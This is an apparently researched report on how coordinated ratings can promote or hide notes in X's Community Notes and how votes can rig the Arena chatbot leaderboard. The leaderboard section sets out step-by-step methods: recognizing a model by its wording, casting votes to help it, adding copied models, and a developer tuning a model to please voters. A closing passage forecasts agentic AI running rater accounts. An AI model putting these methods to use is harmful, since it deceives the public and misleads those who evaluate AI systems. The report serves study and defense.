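The factor multiplying R, A₁ − S₁x, is the leverage that the new rater's position provides. It is the weight from the previous section, S₂ + Λ − f_u S₁, in slightly different notation. It can be negative if the new rater is far enough out on the same side as the existing raters.

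The other two terms in the numerator appear because, in this version of the formula, the total penalty grows with each rating. One pulls the height toward zero. The other pulls the slope toward zero, which raises the height when all the supporters are on one side. The denominator is always positive and grows with the number of ratings, so a single rating matters less on a note that has many.

Now a rater at +0.5 adds a fifth Helpful rating. The old line's height there is −0.07, so R is 0.73. The leverage is 1.15 + 1 = 2.15, and multiplying it by R gives 1.57. The penalty terms subtract 0.03, and the denominator is 5.8. This one rating from the opposing side therefore raises the score by 0.27 to 0.54, from well below the threshold to well above it.

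The same rating from a rater at −0.5 doesn't change the score, which stays at 0.275 however many more such ratings arrive. The line already predicts 0.62 there, so the surprise is tiny. The leverage is also only 0.15, and the penalty terms cancel the remaining effect.

These numbers make an attack look easier than it is. The penalties in this example scale with the note's own five ratings. With X's own scaling, a note with five ratings faces the same penalties as a note with the average number, about 69. Replacing Nλ_f with 2.07 and Nλ_i with 10.35 gives the right-hand column:

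| Fifth rating | Score with per-note penalties | Score with X's scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.14 |
| Helpful from −0.5 | 0.275 | 0.15 |
| Helpful from 0 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Helpful from +0.5 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Helpful from −1 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Not Helpful from −1 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Position still matters in the right-hand column, but no single rating gets the note anywhere near 0.40. With X's scaling, even perfectly balanced and unanimous support produces a score of only 0.66N / (N + 10.35), so a note needs at least 16 Helpful ratings from raters of average leniency to pass. (The formal minimum is lower: according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), X considers a note for display once it has five ratings.)

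### When an objection raises the score

The last row of the table is odd. With per-note penalties, a Not Helpful rating from a rater at −1 raises the note's score from 0.275 to 0.60, while a Helpful rating from the same position raises it only to 0.34. No other single rating from between −1 and 1 would raise the score as much as that Not Helpful rating does.

In the picture, the only points before the objection are four high ones at −0.5, and the line slopes down toward the center. The objection adds a low point further to the left. To fit both, the line has to climb from left to right, so it now rises from 0.22 at −1 through 0.41 at −0.5 to 0.60 at the center, where there are still no raters. In terms of viewpoint, people on one side like the note and someone more extreme on that side dislikes it. The program therefore estimates that the note leans the other way, and raises its score as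 if people who have not rated it supported it.

In the formula, the leverage at −1 is 1.15 − 2 = −0.85 and the surprise is −1.30, so their product is positive.

The objection raises the score because the program also refits the slope. If the slope stayed at −0.69, the objection would cut the score to 0.04, but the new slope more than makes up the loss. Goyal and colleagues describe the score with the slope held fixed. It is then a shrunken average of what remains after subtracting the slope's contribution, f_n·x, from each rating, and every rater counts equally. On that description, a low rating can only lower the score, though Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the exact solution has a term linking the score and the slope.

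Selvam and colleagues turn the sign of the leverage into a condition on how the existing raters are spread out:

s² < x̄(x − x̄) − (1 + 1/N)λ_f

Here x̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the existing raters' factors. The right-hand side can be positive only if the new rater's factor has the same sign as x̄ and is further from zero. The existing raters' factors must also be close enough together. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25 − 0.0375 ≈ 0.21 and the variance is zero, so the condition holds easily.

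This condition determines which of the two ratings, given from that position, leaves the note with the higher score. Both ratings may lower the score, so Selvam and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call this the necessary and sufficient condition for a Not Helpful rating to increase it. Suppose two of the four supporters are at −0.05 and two are at −0.95. Their variance is 0.2025, so the condition just holds for a rater at −1. The note's score starts at 0.503. A Not Helpful rating from −1 lowers it to 0.482, and a Helpful one lowers it to 0.477.

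On the real platform, the reversal hardly matters for a note with few ratings. With X's scaling, the last term of the condition becomes 2.07/N, which is more than 0.5 when N is 4, so the reversal disappears, as the table shows. It comes back once a note has nine or more supporters at −0.5, but the effect is weak. With twenty of them, an objection from −1 raises the score from 0.24 to 0.26, while a Helpful rating from +0.5 raises it to 0.30. An attacker with accounts on both sides would seldom choose to exploit the reversal, and Selvam and colleagues say that it is the best move only in rare cases. They still call it arguably undesirable, which seems fair, since a contributor who objects to a note presumably doesn't mean to help it.

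### The Manipulation Resistance Score

The Manipulation Resistance Score, or MRS, is the smallest number of added ratings that lifts a note's intercept above the Helpful threshold. To find it exactly, a program would have to search through every possible set of added ratings. Selvam and colleagues estimate it with a greedy search instead, which takes the best next step each time without looking further ahead:

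1. Find the single rating, meaning a position and a value, that would raise the score most.
2. Add it to the note.
3. Refit the line.
4. Repeat until the score exceeds 0.40, and count the ratings added.

The one-rating formula makes the first step quick. For a given position, the change in the score is linear in the rating's value, so "somewhat helpful" is never the best choice and the program only has to compare Helpful and Not Helpful. For each of those, the best position is either the solution of a quadratic equation or the edge of the range that the attacker's accounts can reach.

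Selvam and colleagues ran the search twice. The first search used factors from −0.4 to 0.4, which their simulated accounts had reached by choosing what to rate. The second used factors from −1 to 1, a range that exists among real contributors but that the simulated accounts did not reach.

The two notes from the start of the section show what the search measures. X's scaling applies, and each note has twenty honest ratings:

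| Honest ratings | Score | Added ratings needed, factors up to ±0.4 | Factors up to ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Helpful, all from −0.5 | 0.24 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 at −0.5 and 10 at +0.5, each group half Helpful and half Not Helpful | 0.11 | 35 | 35 |

For the first note, the search places every added rating as far to the right as it can, because surprise and leverage are both largest there. Adding more accounts at −0.5 would never get the note shown, because its score would level off at 0.29. For the second note, position makes little difference, even over a wider range, because both sides like the note about equally. The added ratings have to outweigh ten honest objections by number.

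The second case also gives a rule of thumb. If a note's raters balance and the new Helpful ratings come from the center, the number required is at least

(0.40 − i_n)(N + 10.35) / 0.26

The number of ratings needed rises with the note's distance from the threshold and the number of ratings it already has. A note at −0.05 needs at least 27 more, even if it has only five ratings. Lopsided notes can need far fewer, and the attack is designed to exploit them.

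### Which notes could fewer than ten ratings move?

Selvam and colleagues estimated the MRS for every note in X's data that was less than two weeks old at the end of January 2025, and so not yet locked. They used X's own penalty scaling throughout. Per-note scaling would have made notes with fewer ratings than average look too easy to move, and those with more ratings look too hard.

These are the shares of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could lift over the threshold:

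| Notes with a starting score | Factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Factors from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (the Not Helpful threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's abstract leads with the claim that an attacker could move 10.7% of "lower quality notes". According to its list of contributions, this figure refers to scores based on at least ten ratings. It also assumes that the attacker's accounts can have positions anywhere from −1 to 1. For accounts in the positions that the simulation actually achieved, the figure is 7.0%. The difference is not large, but 7.0% is the better figure to quote for the complete attack, because the 10.7% relies on a second phase that assumes more than the demonstrated first phase delivered.

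Each row includes the rows above it, which hides how steeply the risk rises with the score. Subtracting the lowest quarter from the lower half leaves the notes between 0.13 and 0.24, of which about 13.5% are movable with the narrower range. Between 0.24 and 0.40 it must be around half. (The exact share depends on how many notes lie above 0.40, which the table doesn't give. It would be 47% if hardly any do and 61% if a fifth do.)

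A few coordinated accounts can get a note shown when it already has a good deal of honest support but lacks it from one side. Selvam and colleagues found that many notes scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 needed fewer than ten more ratings, even when they already had many. The approach failed for every note that contributors had clearly rejected and for almost all notes in the lowest quarter.

Elsewhere, the paper gives 5 to 15 ratings as typical for an attack, with more for highly visible notes. That range can only describe the notes an attacker would choose, since the paper's own table shows that nearly three quarters of the notes below the threshold need ten or more. Whether the average matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a particular note shown under a particular post has to meet that note's MRS, but one who would accept any slanted note on a broad subject can look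 through recent notes and pick the one that needs the fewest ratings.

"Lower quality" here means a score below the median, and no one checked whether the notes were accurate. A true note that only one side likes also gets a low score, so readers might have been better off seeing some of the notes in the 7.0%. The result measures how easily ratings can change whether a note is shown, not how many false notes they could get shown.

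### Why the real number could be lower or higher

Some of the simplifications can make the MRS too high. A greedy search can miss a combination of ratings that work better together than individually, so the true minimum may be smaller than the estimate but can't be larger.

The search also gives every added account the average leniency of 0.17. The model subtracts leniency from each rating, so approval from a harsh rater counts for more. If the accounts in the first example had a leniency of zero, each Helpful rating would have y = 0.83 instead of 0.66, and four accounts at +0.4 could replace five.

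Other simplifications make the MRS too low, and these probably matter more in practice. The MRS counts only the intercept and ignores the limit of 0.5 on the size of a note's factor, which *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) treats as part of the basic publication rule. This limit is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because support from the other side moves the factor toward zero. The note with twenty one-sided supporters starts with a factor of −0.60, which would disqualify it, but the five added ratings bring the factor to −0.26, within the limit.

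X also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the axis. The shortcut in the table with three accounts at +1 would need a fourth account, while the version with five passes. For an attacker whose accounts already cover both sides, this rule adds a rating or two at most. X's other safeguards, none of which are in the MRS, could be much harder to get past. Some discard ratings from accounts that keep acting together, and one compares the score with ratings that X itself solicited.

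Finally, the calculation assumes that only the attacker adds ratings. But a note that passes the threshold appears under the post, where many more contributors see it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 43,782 notes that reached public display between late 2022 and mid-2024. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% as soon as a note appeared. Later, 30.2% of the notes lost their Helpful status.

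A note just above the threshold can easily fall back below it. After the five added ratings, the first example scores 0.41. One Not Helpful rating from a contributor at the center lowers it to 0.38, and the attacker then needs another account to bring it back to 0.40. This back-and-forth could continue for some time on a popular post.

The 30.2% is not the rate at which the crowd catches bad notes, however. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings after display leaned more toward Helpful overall. The shift toward Not Helpful came from the small group of raters whose past ratings disagreed with the note writer's. They think this polarization explains much of the loss, more than any fault in the notes does. So the extra attention does not reliably work against a manipulated note, and it may sometimes bring in honest supporters who keep it up.

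The MRS also counts ratings only until the note crosses the threshold for being shown. An attacker who wants the note to stay up for two weeks has to deal with later ratings too, but one who needs it for only a few hours, while a post is spreading, may not have to.

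## Can coordinated raters hide a sound note, and has it happened?

In simulations, coordinated raters can hide a sound note. On X, journalists have documented organized attempts to do so, and some of the targeted notes disappeared, but the published evidence doesn't establish that the organized ratings caused this.

### How a few objectors can block a popular note

A rule that requires agreement between two sides gives each side a veto. Suppose 300 contributors at −0.4 on the viewpoint axis have rated a note "helpful", and ten contributors at +0.4 also see it. With X's scaling, and 0.17 again for μ and each rater's leniency, the ten decide the outcome:

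| What the ten contributors do | Share of ratings that are Helpful | Note's score |
|---|---|---|
| Rate it Helpful | 100% | 0.55 |
| Don't rate it | 100% | 0.36 |
| Rate it Not Helpful | 97% | 0.23 |

The note would pass in every row under Birdwatch's old 84% rule, but under the current formula it passes only if the ten approve. The model can explain most of the other 300 ratings by viewpoint, so the score depends heavily on the few ratings from the other side. X also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side, so one side can block a note by not rating it.

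This veto also keeps one-sided notes off the platform, and it works the same way whether the ten objectors distrust the note's source, want to protect their party, or are all accounts run by one person.

### Taking down a note that is already public

In an appendix, Selvam and colleagues reversed the search behind the Manipulation Resistance Score, adding the ratings that lower a displayed note's score fastest until it falls below 0.40. They report that a handful of ratings would be enough to hide many notes, but they show the results only as a plot, without the percentages they give for promotion.

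A note with 30 Helpful ratings, half from raters at −0.4 and half from raters at +0.4, scores 0.49. Six Not Helpful ratings from raters at +0.4 lower the score to 0.395. All six can come from the same side, so the attacker doesn't need to give accounts opposing histories.

Coordinated raters still benefit from having opposing histories when they target a note with more support, because the model attributes part of a one-sided objection to viewpoint, just as it does with one-sided approval. A note with 50 Helpful ratings from each side scores 0.60. Bringing it below 0.39 takes 44 objections if they all come from raters at +0.4, but 32 if they come equally from both sides.

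The example uses 0.39 because of a rule called CRH ("currently rated helpful") inertia. In some cases, a note that became public by reaching 0.40 has to fall below 0.39 before X hides it. This stops a note from repeatedly appearing and disappearing as its score crosses the threshold. With this rule, hiding the note with 30 supporters takes seven objections instead of six.

Another rule can make a takedown easier. Contributors can attach tags that explain their rating, such as "Sources not included or unreliable". If a note collects many negative tags, X's Tag Outlier Filtering raises the score it needs from 0.40 to 0.50. The note with 30 supporters scores 0.49 before anyone objects, so an attacker would only need enough ratings with negative tags to trigger the rule. Selvam and colleagues left both rules out of their count and warn against relying on its exact numbers.

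A hidden note may also be hard to restore. Chuai and colleagues found that notes receive more ratings once they become public, so a hidden note probably misses some ratings from people who would have supported it. If it is still hidden when X locks its status after two weeks, it stays hidden.

### A simulation where the right answer is known

X's data show which notes became public, but not which ones deserved to, so Truong, Wu and colleagues, mostly at Indiana University, simulated raters and notes in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They generated ratings, ran X's open-source algorithm on them, and compared its estimates with the true values.

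A simulated rater's choice depends on how far the sum in the Community Notes formula lies above or below one half:

z = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n − 0.5

P(Helpful) = e^(γz) / (1 + e^(γz) + e^(−γz))

The probability of Not Helpful is the same expression with the sign of z reversed in the numerator, and the remaining probability goes to Somewhat Helpful. The number γ controls how consistent raters are. Truong and colleagues set it to 30, so a rater with z = 0.1 chooses Helpful 95% of the time. With their settings, the mix of ratings closely matched X's.

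The main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. The distributions of ratings per note and per rater were copied from X's data. A note counted as deserving to be public if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its true factor was between −0.5 and 0.5.

They measured four kinds of error. The last column gives each one for an invented set of 1,000 notes, of which 200 are helpful. The system shows 120 of the helpful notes and 60 of the unhelpful ones.

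| Error rate | What it measures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay hidden | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| Pollution | Share of public notes that are unhelpful | 60 of 180 = 33% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that become public | 60 of 800 = 7.5% |
| Waste | Share of hidden notes that are helpful | 80 of 820 = 9.8% |

The infiltration and waste rates look reassuring here because most notes are unhelpful and most stay hidden. An operator who watched only those rates would not notice that the system had lost two in five of its good notes.

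Even with honest raters, the simulated system hid more than 40% of helpful notes in most conditions. When raters differed widely in leniency, it hid over 80%. Pollution came close to 80% when the notes were highly polarized. Infiltration and waste rarely exceeded 20%. (In the baseline, with no polarization and little variation in leniency, suppression was between 30% and 40%.)

Real contributors rate a tiny fraction of all notes, which probably explains much of this. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones, although that test also used a narrower spread of note quality. Because many sound notes fail without any attack, an attack is harder to recognize.

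### How many bad raters does it take?

Truong and colleagues then replaced some honest raters with bad ones, who rated unhelpful notes honestly but swapped their Helpful and Not Helpful ratings on helpful notes. "Indiscriminate" bad raters did this to every helpful note, while "coordinated" ones did it only to those on one side of the axis.

The system broke down when indiscriminate bad raters made up about 12% of all raters. Every helpful note stayed hidden, and only unhelpful notes became public. When the bad raters misbehaved only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to break the system.

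Coordinated bad raters had to make up a larger share of raters, about 20%, to hide all the helpful notes they targeted. The share of targeted notes that became public fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the share for the other side's notes rose slightly. To readers, the system would still appear to work, but it would correct only one side.

In a population without polarization, whose members rated notes from both sides equally, coordinated bad raters had to make up about 20% of raters to hide 90% of the notes they targeted. In other populations, the share needed ranged from 5% to 19%. It was lower when raters were polarized, and also when they mostly rated notes from one side, whether their own or the other.

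The helpfulness filter, which requires a rater's ratings to match the notes' outcomes at least 66% of the time, should remove such raters. Suppose a bad rater has 30 ratings that the filter can check, 12 of them on good notes. He rates those 12 Not Helpful and rates the other 18 honestly. If the good notes still get Helpful status, his ratings match the outcomes 60% of the time and the filter removes him. But if enough others do the same and the 12 notes get Not Helpful status, all 30 of his ratings match, and the filter counts the honest raters who supported those notes as wrong.

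In the simulations, the filter caught almost all the bad raters until their share reached a critical level, then stopped catching them. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the people it removed were honest, even while it was still catching the bad ones.

The bad ratings probably break the system by distorting the model's estimates, and the filter probably fails because it relies on those estimates. Truong and colleagues blame the breakdown on the filter's failure, but this is doubtful because the error rates in their appendix were much the same with the filter switched off.

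### Five percent of what?

X's data from June 2025 contain 1,153,498 raters. Five percent of them would be about 58,000, 12% about 138,000, and 20% about 231,000. Running that many accounts would be very hard, so the simulation does not show that a small group could disable Community Notes.

But hiding one note takes far fewer bad raters. The simulation assigned raters to notes at random, so if 20% of all raters were bad, so were about 20% of those on a typical note. Real contributors, however, choose what to rate. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that the median note on X has 26 ratings. Five raters are 19% of 26 but a negligible share of a million. An attacker who can send the same five accounts to every note they want to hide therefore doesn't need to control 5% of all raters.

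Truong and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 notes to check whether size affected their results, and the error rates barely changed. But they ran these checks with 25% bad raters, which is above every threshold they had found. The checks therefore show that a large attack still works in a larger system, but not whether the thresholds stay at the same percentages.

The simulation makes the attack easier in two other ways. The bad raters know each note's true helpfulness, and the publication test uses only the note's intercept and factor, without X's other safeguards.

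### Two campaigns on the real platform

The publication Indicator found a group of five X accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from Conservative Party posts. The group concentrated on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts linked to the party. It rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets unhelpful. The accounts also wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which contributors use to argue to each other that a post needs no correction. They sometimes used identical text in these notes. Two of the five accounts were active almost only during the election.

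Identical wording and near-total agreement are good evidence of coordination. Indicator calls this possibly the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, and says it is unclear who was behind it. The group wasn't always wrong in its arguments, and it failed to remove some of the notes.

The evidence about its effect is weaker. Indicator reports that the targeted tweets appear to have lost visible notes at a higher rate than usual. But notes on a prime minister's election posts also attract sincere objections from his supporters, and notes often lose their status without any known campaign. Chuai and colleagues put the general rate at 30.2%. One would expect a higher rate on contested political posts even without the five accounts.

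X's public data allow a more direct test. Someone could delete the five accounts' ratings, rerun the scoring code, and see which notes would have stayed public. Five objections can matter to a note just above the threshold, but they would do little to one with a hundred supporters on both sides.

Indicator says its findings fit the 5–20% range that Truong and colleagues reported. The findings fit only if the percentage refers to the raters of a single note, because five accounts are thousands of times too few to reach that share of all contributors.

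Other campaigns have recruited in public. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism searched Telegram, a messaging service, for appeals to rate notes down. *Get Noted* (2025), its report in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes one. In March 2025, an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim reached Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. After about 24 hours, the note lost its Helpful status.

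The Tow Center found at least twenty other appeals from Shadow of Ezra and another channel, The General. These appeals show people trying to organize ratings. The sequence of events fits a successful campaign, but the Tow Center didn't report how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors or how many of those contributors did as the channel asked. Without those numbers, we can't separate the appeal's effect from the effect of the additional raters who see any note once it becomes public.

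Both cases are closer to Truong and colleagues' coordinated bad raters than to the two-phase attack, which neither case documents. The UK accounts pushed in one direction throughout. The Telegram channels addressed real subscribers, who may all have had similar views and needed no false histories. Both cases also fit the way takedowns work, since objections from one side can be enough to take down a note.

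The Telegram appeals also make enforcement harder, because a platform could verify that every rater was a different person and still face raters who had organized to reject a note.

### Sincere disagreement with the same result

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied what happens to political notes in general, using all 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had published by March 2025. They estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament each account followed, then compared those estimates with the viewpoints that the Community Notes model assigned to notes on the accounts' posts.

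On real data, the model found the main political divide in every country. An account's position on that divide predicted quite well which side of the model's axis its notes fell on, with an average AUC of 0.81 (guessing would give 0.5). Alexander Stewart, one of Truong's coauthors, told Indicator that X's algorithm is "bad at inferring people's bias". That may still be true of individual raters, or of data that bad raters have distorted.

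Because the model finds the divide, notes on divisive subjects have trouble getting approval from both sides. In four elections, notes about the election reached Helpful status less often than notes in the country as a whole. The figures cover the period from a month before each vote to a week after it:

| Election | Election notes reaching Helpful | All notes reaching Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
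| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonations reached Helpful status. Few people feel any loyalty to a scammer.

These rates don't show how many good election notes the system hid, because some of the failed notes were probably partisan or wrong, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check their accuracy. The rates do provide a baseline for the UK case. In proportion to all notes, the shortfall in the British election was about the same as in France and slightly smaller than in Germany. But five accounts working on 84 tweets would barely affect national figures, so the comparison neither confirms nor rules out an effect on those tweets.

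A rumor about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026 is a clearer example of accurate notes failing. Posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate, had received none of them. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed updated the candidates in two groups, a minute apart, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

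Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) counted 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false, and many cited the county's official results. Eight others argued it was true. None of the 60 reached Helpful status.

NoteTracker, a dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, classed nearly all the notes as "No Consensus", so a shortage of raters doesn't explain the failure. Agents of Influence attributes the deadlock to raters who were committed to the fraud story, and describes their disagreement as a possible veto over a basic fact-check. The data came from a download on 10 June, before X would have locked the notes' status, so some could have passed later, after the rumor had spread.

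The note counts alone can't rule out that some objectors had organized. But ordinary loyalty is enough to explain the outcome, because sincere rejection of an accurate note affects the note's score in the same way as coordinated rejection. To show that a campaign hid a note, an investigator needs both other evidence, such as the copied text in the UK case, and an estimate of what would have happened without the campaign.

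### Meta's Oversight Board on AI-run accounts

In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions and advises it on policy, published its opinion on taking the notes program beyond the United States. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that coordinated networks could use the rating system to discredit opposing views or to publish notes that don't reflect real agreement. It expects AI tools, "particularly agentic AI", to increase the danger by making it easier to create and manage accounts on a large scale. (Agentic AI means programs that carry out tasks on their own.)

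The Oversight Board was also concerned that coordinated raters could remove a note from public view on Meta's platforms, since its status doesn't lock until two weeks after it becomes public. The Board recommended that Meta leave out countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks until data show that its safeguards work.

Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors' behavior and has so far detected no coordinated gaming of the program. It also said it admits people from a waitlist gradually and at random, which makes it harder to get a group of accounts in together. The Board had only high-level figures from Meta, so it couldn't judge whether these measures were adequate. The Board's warning about AI is a forecast, and its opinion reports no case of AI-run accounts manipulating notes.

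As evidence of the risk, the Board cites the finding that 5–20% of raters can suppress targeted notes. Attackers reaching that share is a more realistic concern for a new program than for X's. Meta's program had about 70,000 users by September 2025, according to company figures that Truong and colleagues cite, so 5% would be 3,500 accounts. In a newly added country with 5,000 contributors, 5% would be 250 accounts.

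## Do other systems that rank by votes share the weakness?

Other systems also infer something from votes before producing a result. Chatbot leaderboards infer how strong each model is, reputation systems infer how far to trust each rater, and Polis, a tool for public consultations, infers which opinion groups exist. Attackers can exploit all three inferences using votes that the rules allow, but only reputation systems and Polis, like Community Notes, infer something about the voters themselves.

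### Votes between unnamed chatbots

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Each comparison is a battle. Arena turns the votes into a leaderboard using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength ξ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^ξ_A / (e^ξ_A + e^ξ_B)

The program picks the strengths that make the observed votes most likely and converts them to a scale like the one used in chess. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

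Suppose chatbot A has beaten C in 60 of 100 battles, B has beaten C in 64 of 100, and A and B have never met. An attacker wants A to overtake B:

| Votes added | A's lead over C | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 100 |
| 10 for A over C | 97 | 100 |
| 10 for C over B | 70 | 57 |

Ten votes for A leave it just behind B. Ten votes against B in battles that don't include A put A ahead, because they lower B's rating. Each of these votes also moves the ratings further than a vote for A does, because the model predicted that B would win, and an upset changes the estimates more than a predicted result. The same ten upsets would still reverse the order if A and B had also met 100 times and split the wins evenly.

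Honest votes can affect a ranking as much as fake ones. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM Research changed which model ranked first by deleting two of 57,477 votes. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The top two models were evidently almost tied, so the result shows that first place meant little, but not that someone could easily raise a weak model's rank.

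### Recognizing a model and voting for it

Anonymity is supposed to stop people from voting for a favorite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* by collecting answers from 22 models to the same prompts and training a simple classifier on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier could tell a target model's answers from the others' more than 95% of the time.

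They then simulated an attacker with 95% accuracy on about 1.7 million historical votes. The attacker votes only when the classifier recognizes the target, so most battles produce no vote:

| Change in rank | Votes | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their own results, raising the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 votes and pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125.

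*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) used a smaller set of 55,000 votes on 64 models. When adversaries cast 10% of the votes on a model, Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th and Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th to 29th. At 1%, however, Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places, so the smallest effects are hard to separate from chance. Careless votes, which individually look much like honest differences in taste, also distorted the ranking. With 10% random votes, one of the three models tested rose five places and another fell five.

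In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues also had a program submit 100 votes on the live site, all of them "tie" to avoid favoring a model. The votes went through despite Arena's bot detection. About 20% of the answers came from a model family that appeared publicly two days later, which suggests that Arena was showing new models more often. A developer promoting a new model would therefore get more chances to vote for it.

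### Using every battle

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, removed the need to wait for the target model to appear in a battle. Their attacker identifies both models in every battle, calculates how each possible vote would change the gap between the target and the model ranked one place above it, and casts the vote that helps the target most.

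Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million votes across 129 models. With 20,000 votes and perfect identification, the first method raised the target about ten places on average. Voting only in the target's own battles raised it about five. When they kept the target out of all new battles, voting only in its battles gained nothing, while the first method still gained five or six places.

According to the abstract, hundreds of rigged votes can improve a ranking, but gaining five places took 5,000 votes and gaining about 22 took 50,000. A harder test used 25 models and a trained classifier instead of perfect identification. The average gain in that test was three to five places, depending on whether the attacker had the voting history or only the public scores.

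In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found a rule that takes less effort. The attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise for the weaker model. Adding at most 10,000 such votes to a dataset of about 100,000 raised some models by as many as 15 places.

### Sincere votes can mislead too

Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack in which every vote can be sincere. A model's supporters ask questions in an area where it does well, then vote for whichever answer is better. Adding battles in Hungarian, for example, lifted reka-core from 33rd place to 18th. The supporters don't need to identify which model wrote an answer, and checking whether voters prefer the better answer wouldn't detect the attack. The ranking is distorted because such questions make up a larger share of the votes than of ordinary use.

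A third attack adds models instead of votes. Suppose model B beats model A in 55% of their battles, while A beats model C in 68% and B beats C in 60%. If all pairs meet equally often, B has the higher average win rate, 57.5% to A's 56.5%. If someone then enters an exact copy of C, A's average rises to 60.3% and B's to 58.3%, so A takes the lead even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

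Fleisig and colleagues explain this through the Borda count, an election method in which each voter's ranking gives a candidate points for every rival placed below it. Bradley-Terry rankings implicitly follow the same rule, and political scientists have long known that extra candidates can change its results. In the Arena data, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised target models by up to 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. Combining copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

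The number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so matching the effect of 10,000 manipulated votes in the test would take around 500,000 there. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the test.

### Defending the leaderboard

Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers to estimate what an attack would cost. Without defenses, the main expense was building the classifier, at about $440. If Arena counted only votes on new prompts, an attacker would need a separate classifier for each battle, at about $2.20 each, and the 206,000 battles in the most expensive promotion in the table would cost roughly $450,000. This defense wouldn't stop a developer who can recognize its own model by a hidden watermark.

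They also proposed comparing each user's votes with those of ordinary users. The test catches an attacker who votes at random when the target is absent, but not one who votes according to the public ranking. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores would expose the second attacker, because his votes would match the false scores, but it would also give honest readers a less accurate leaderboard.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. With this filter, their attack gained six or seven places instead of about ten. Such a filter also discards honest upsets, which are needed to correct a wrong ranking.

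Fleisig and colleagues tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models, to limit the effect of copied models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, to limit the effect of chosen prompts.

Arena has changed which votes it counts since the 2025 studies. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began in September 2025 to remove votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026, it started applying its filters more consistently, including the one for answers that reveal a model's identity, and rankings barely changed. Since May 2026, it has also counted votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats. Arena introduced these battles to collect more votes, and a larger total also means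 that an attacker needs more votes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. It also requires developers who release a model early on Arena to confirm that the public version will be identical. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customized to please voters, and Arena responded by promising to revise its policies (Willison, 2025), although the votes in that case could all have been genuine.

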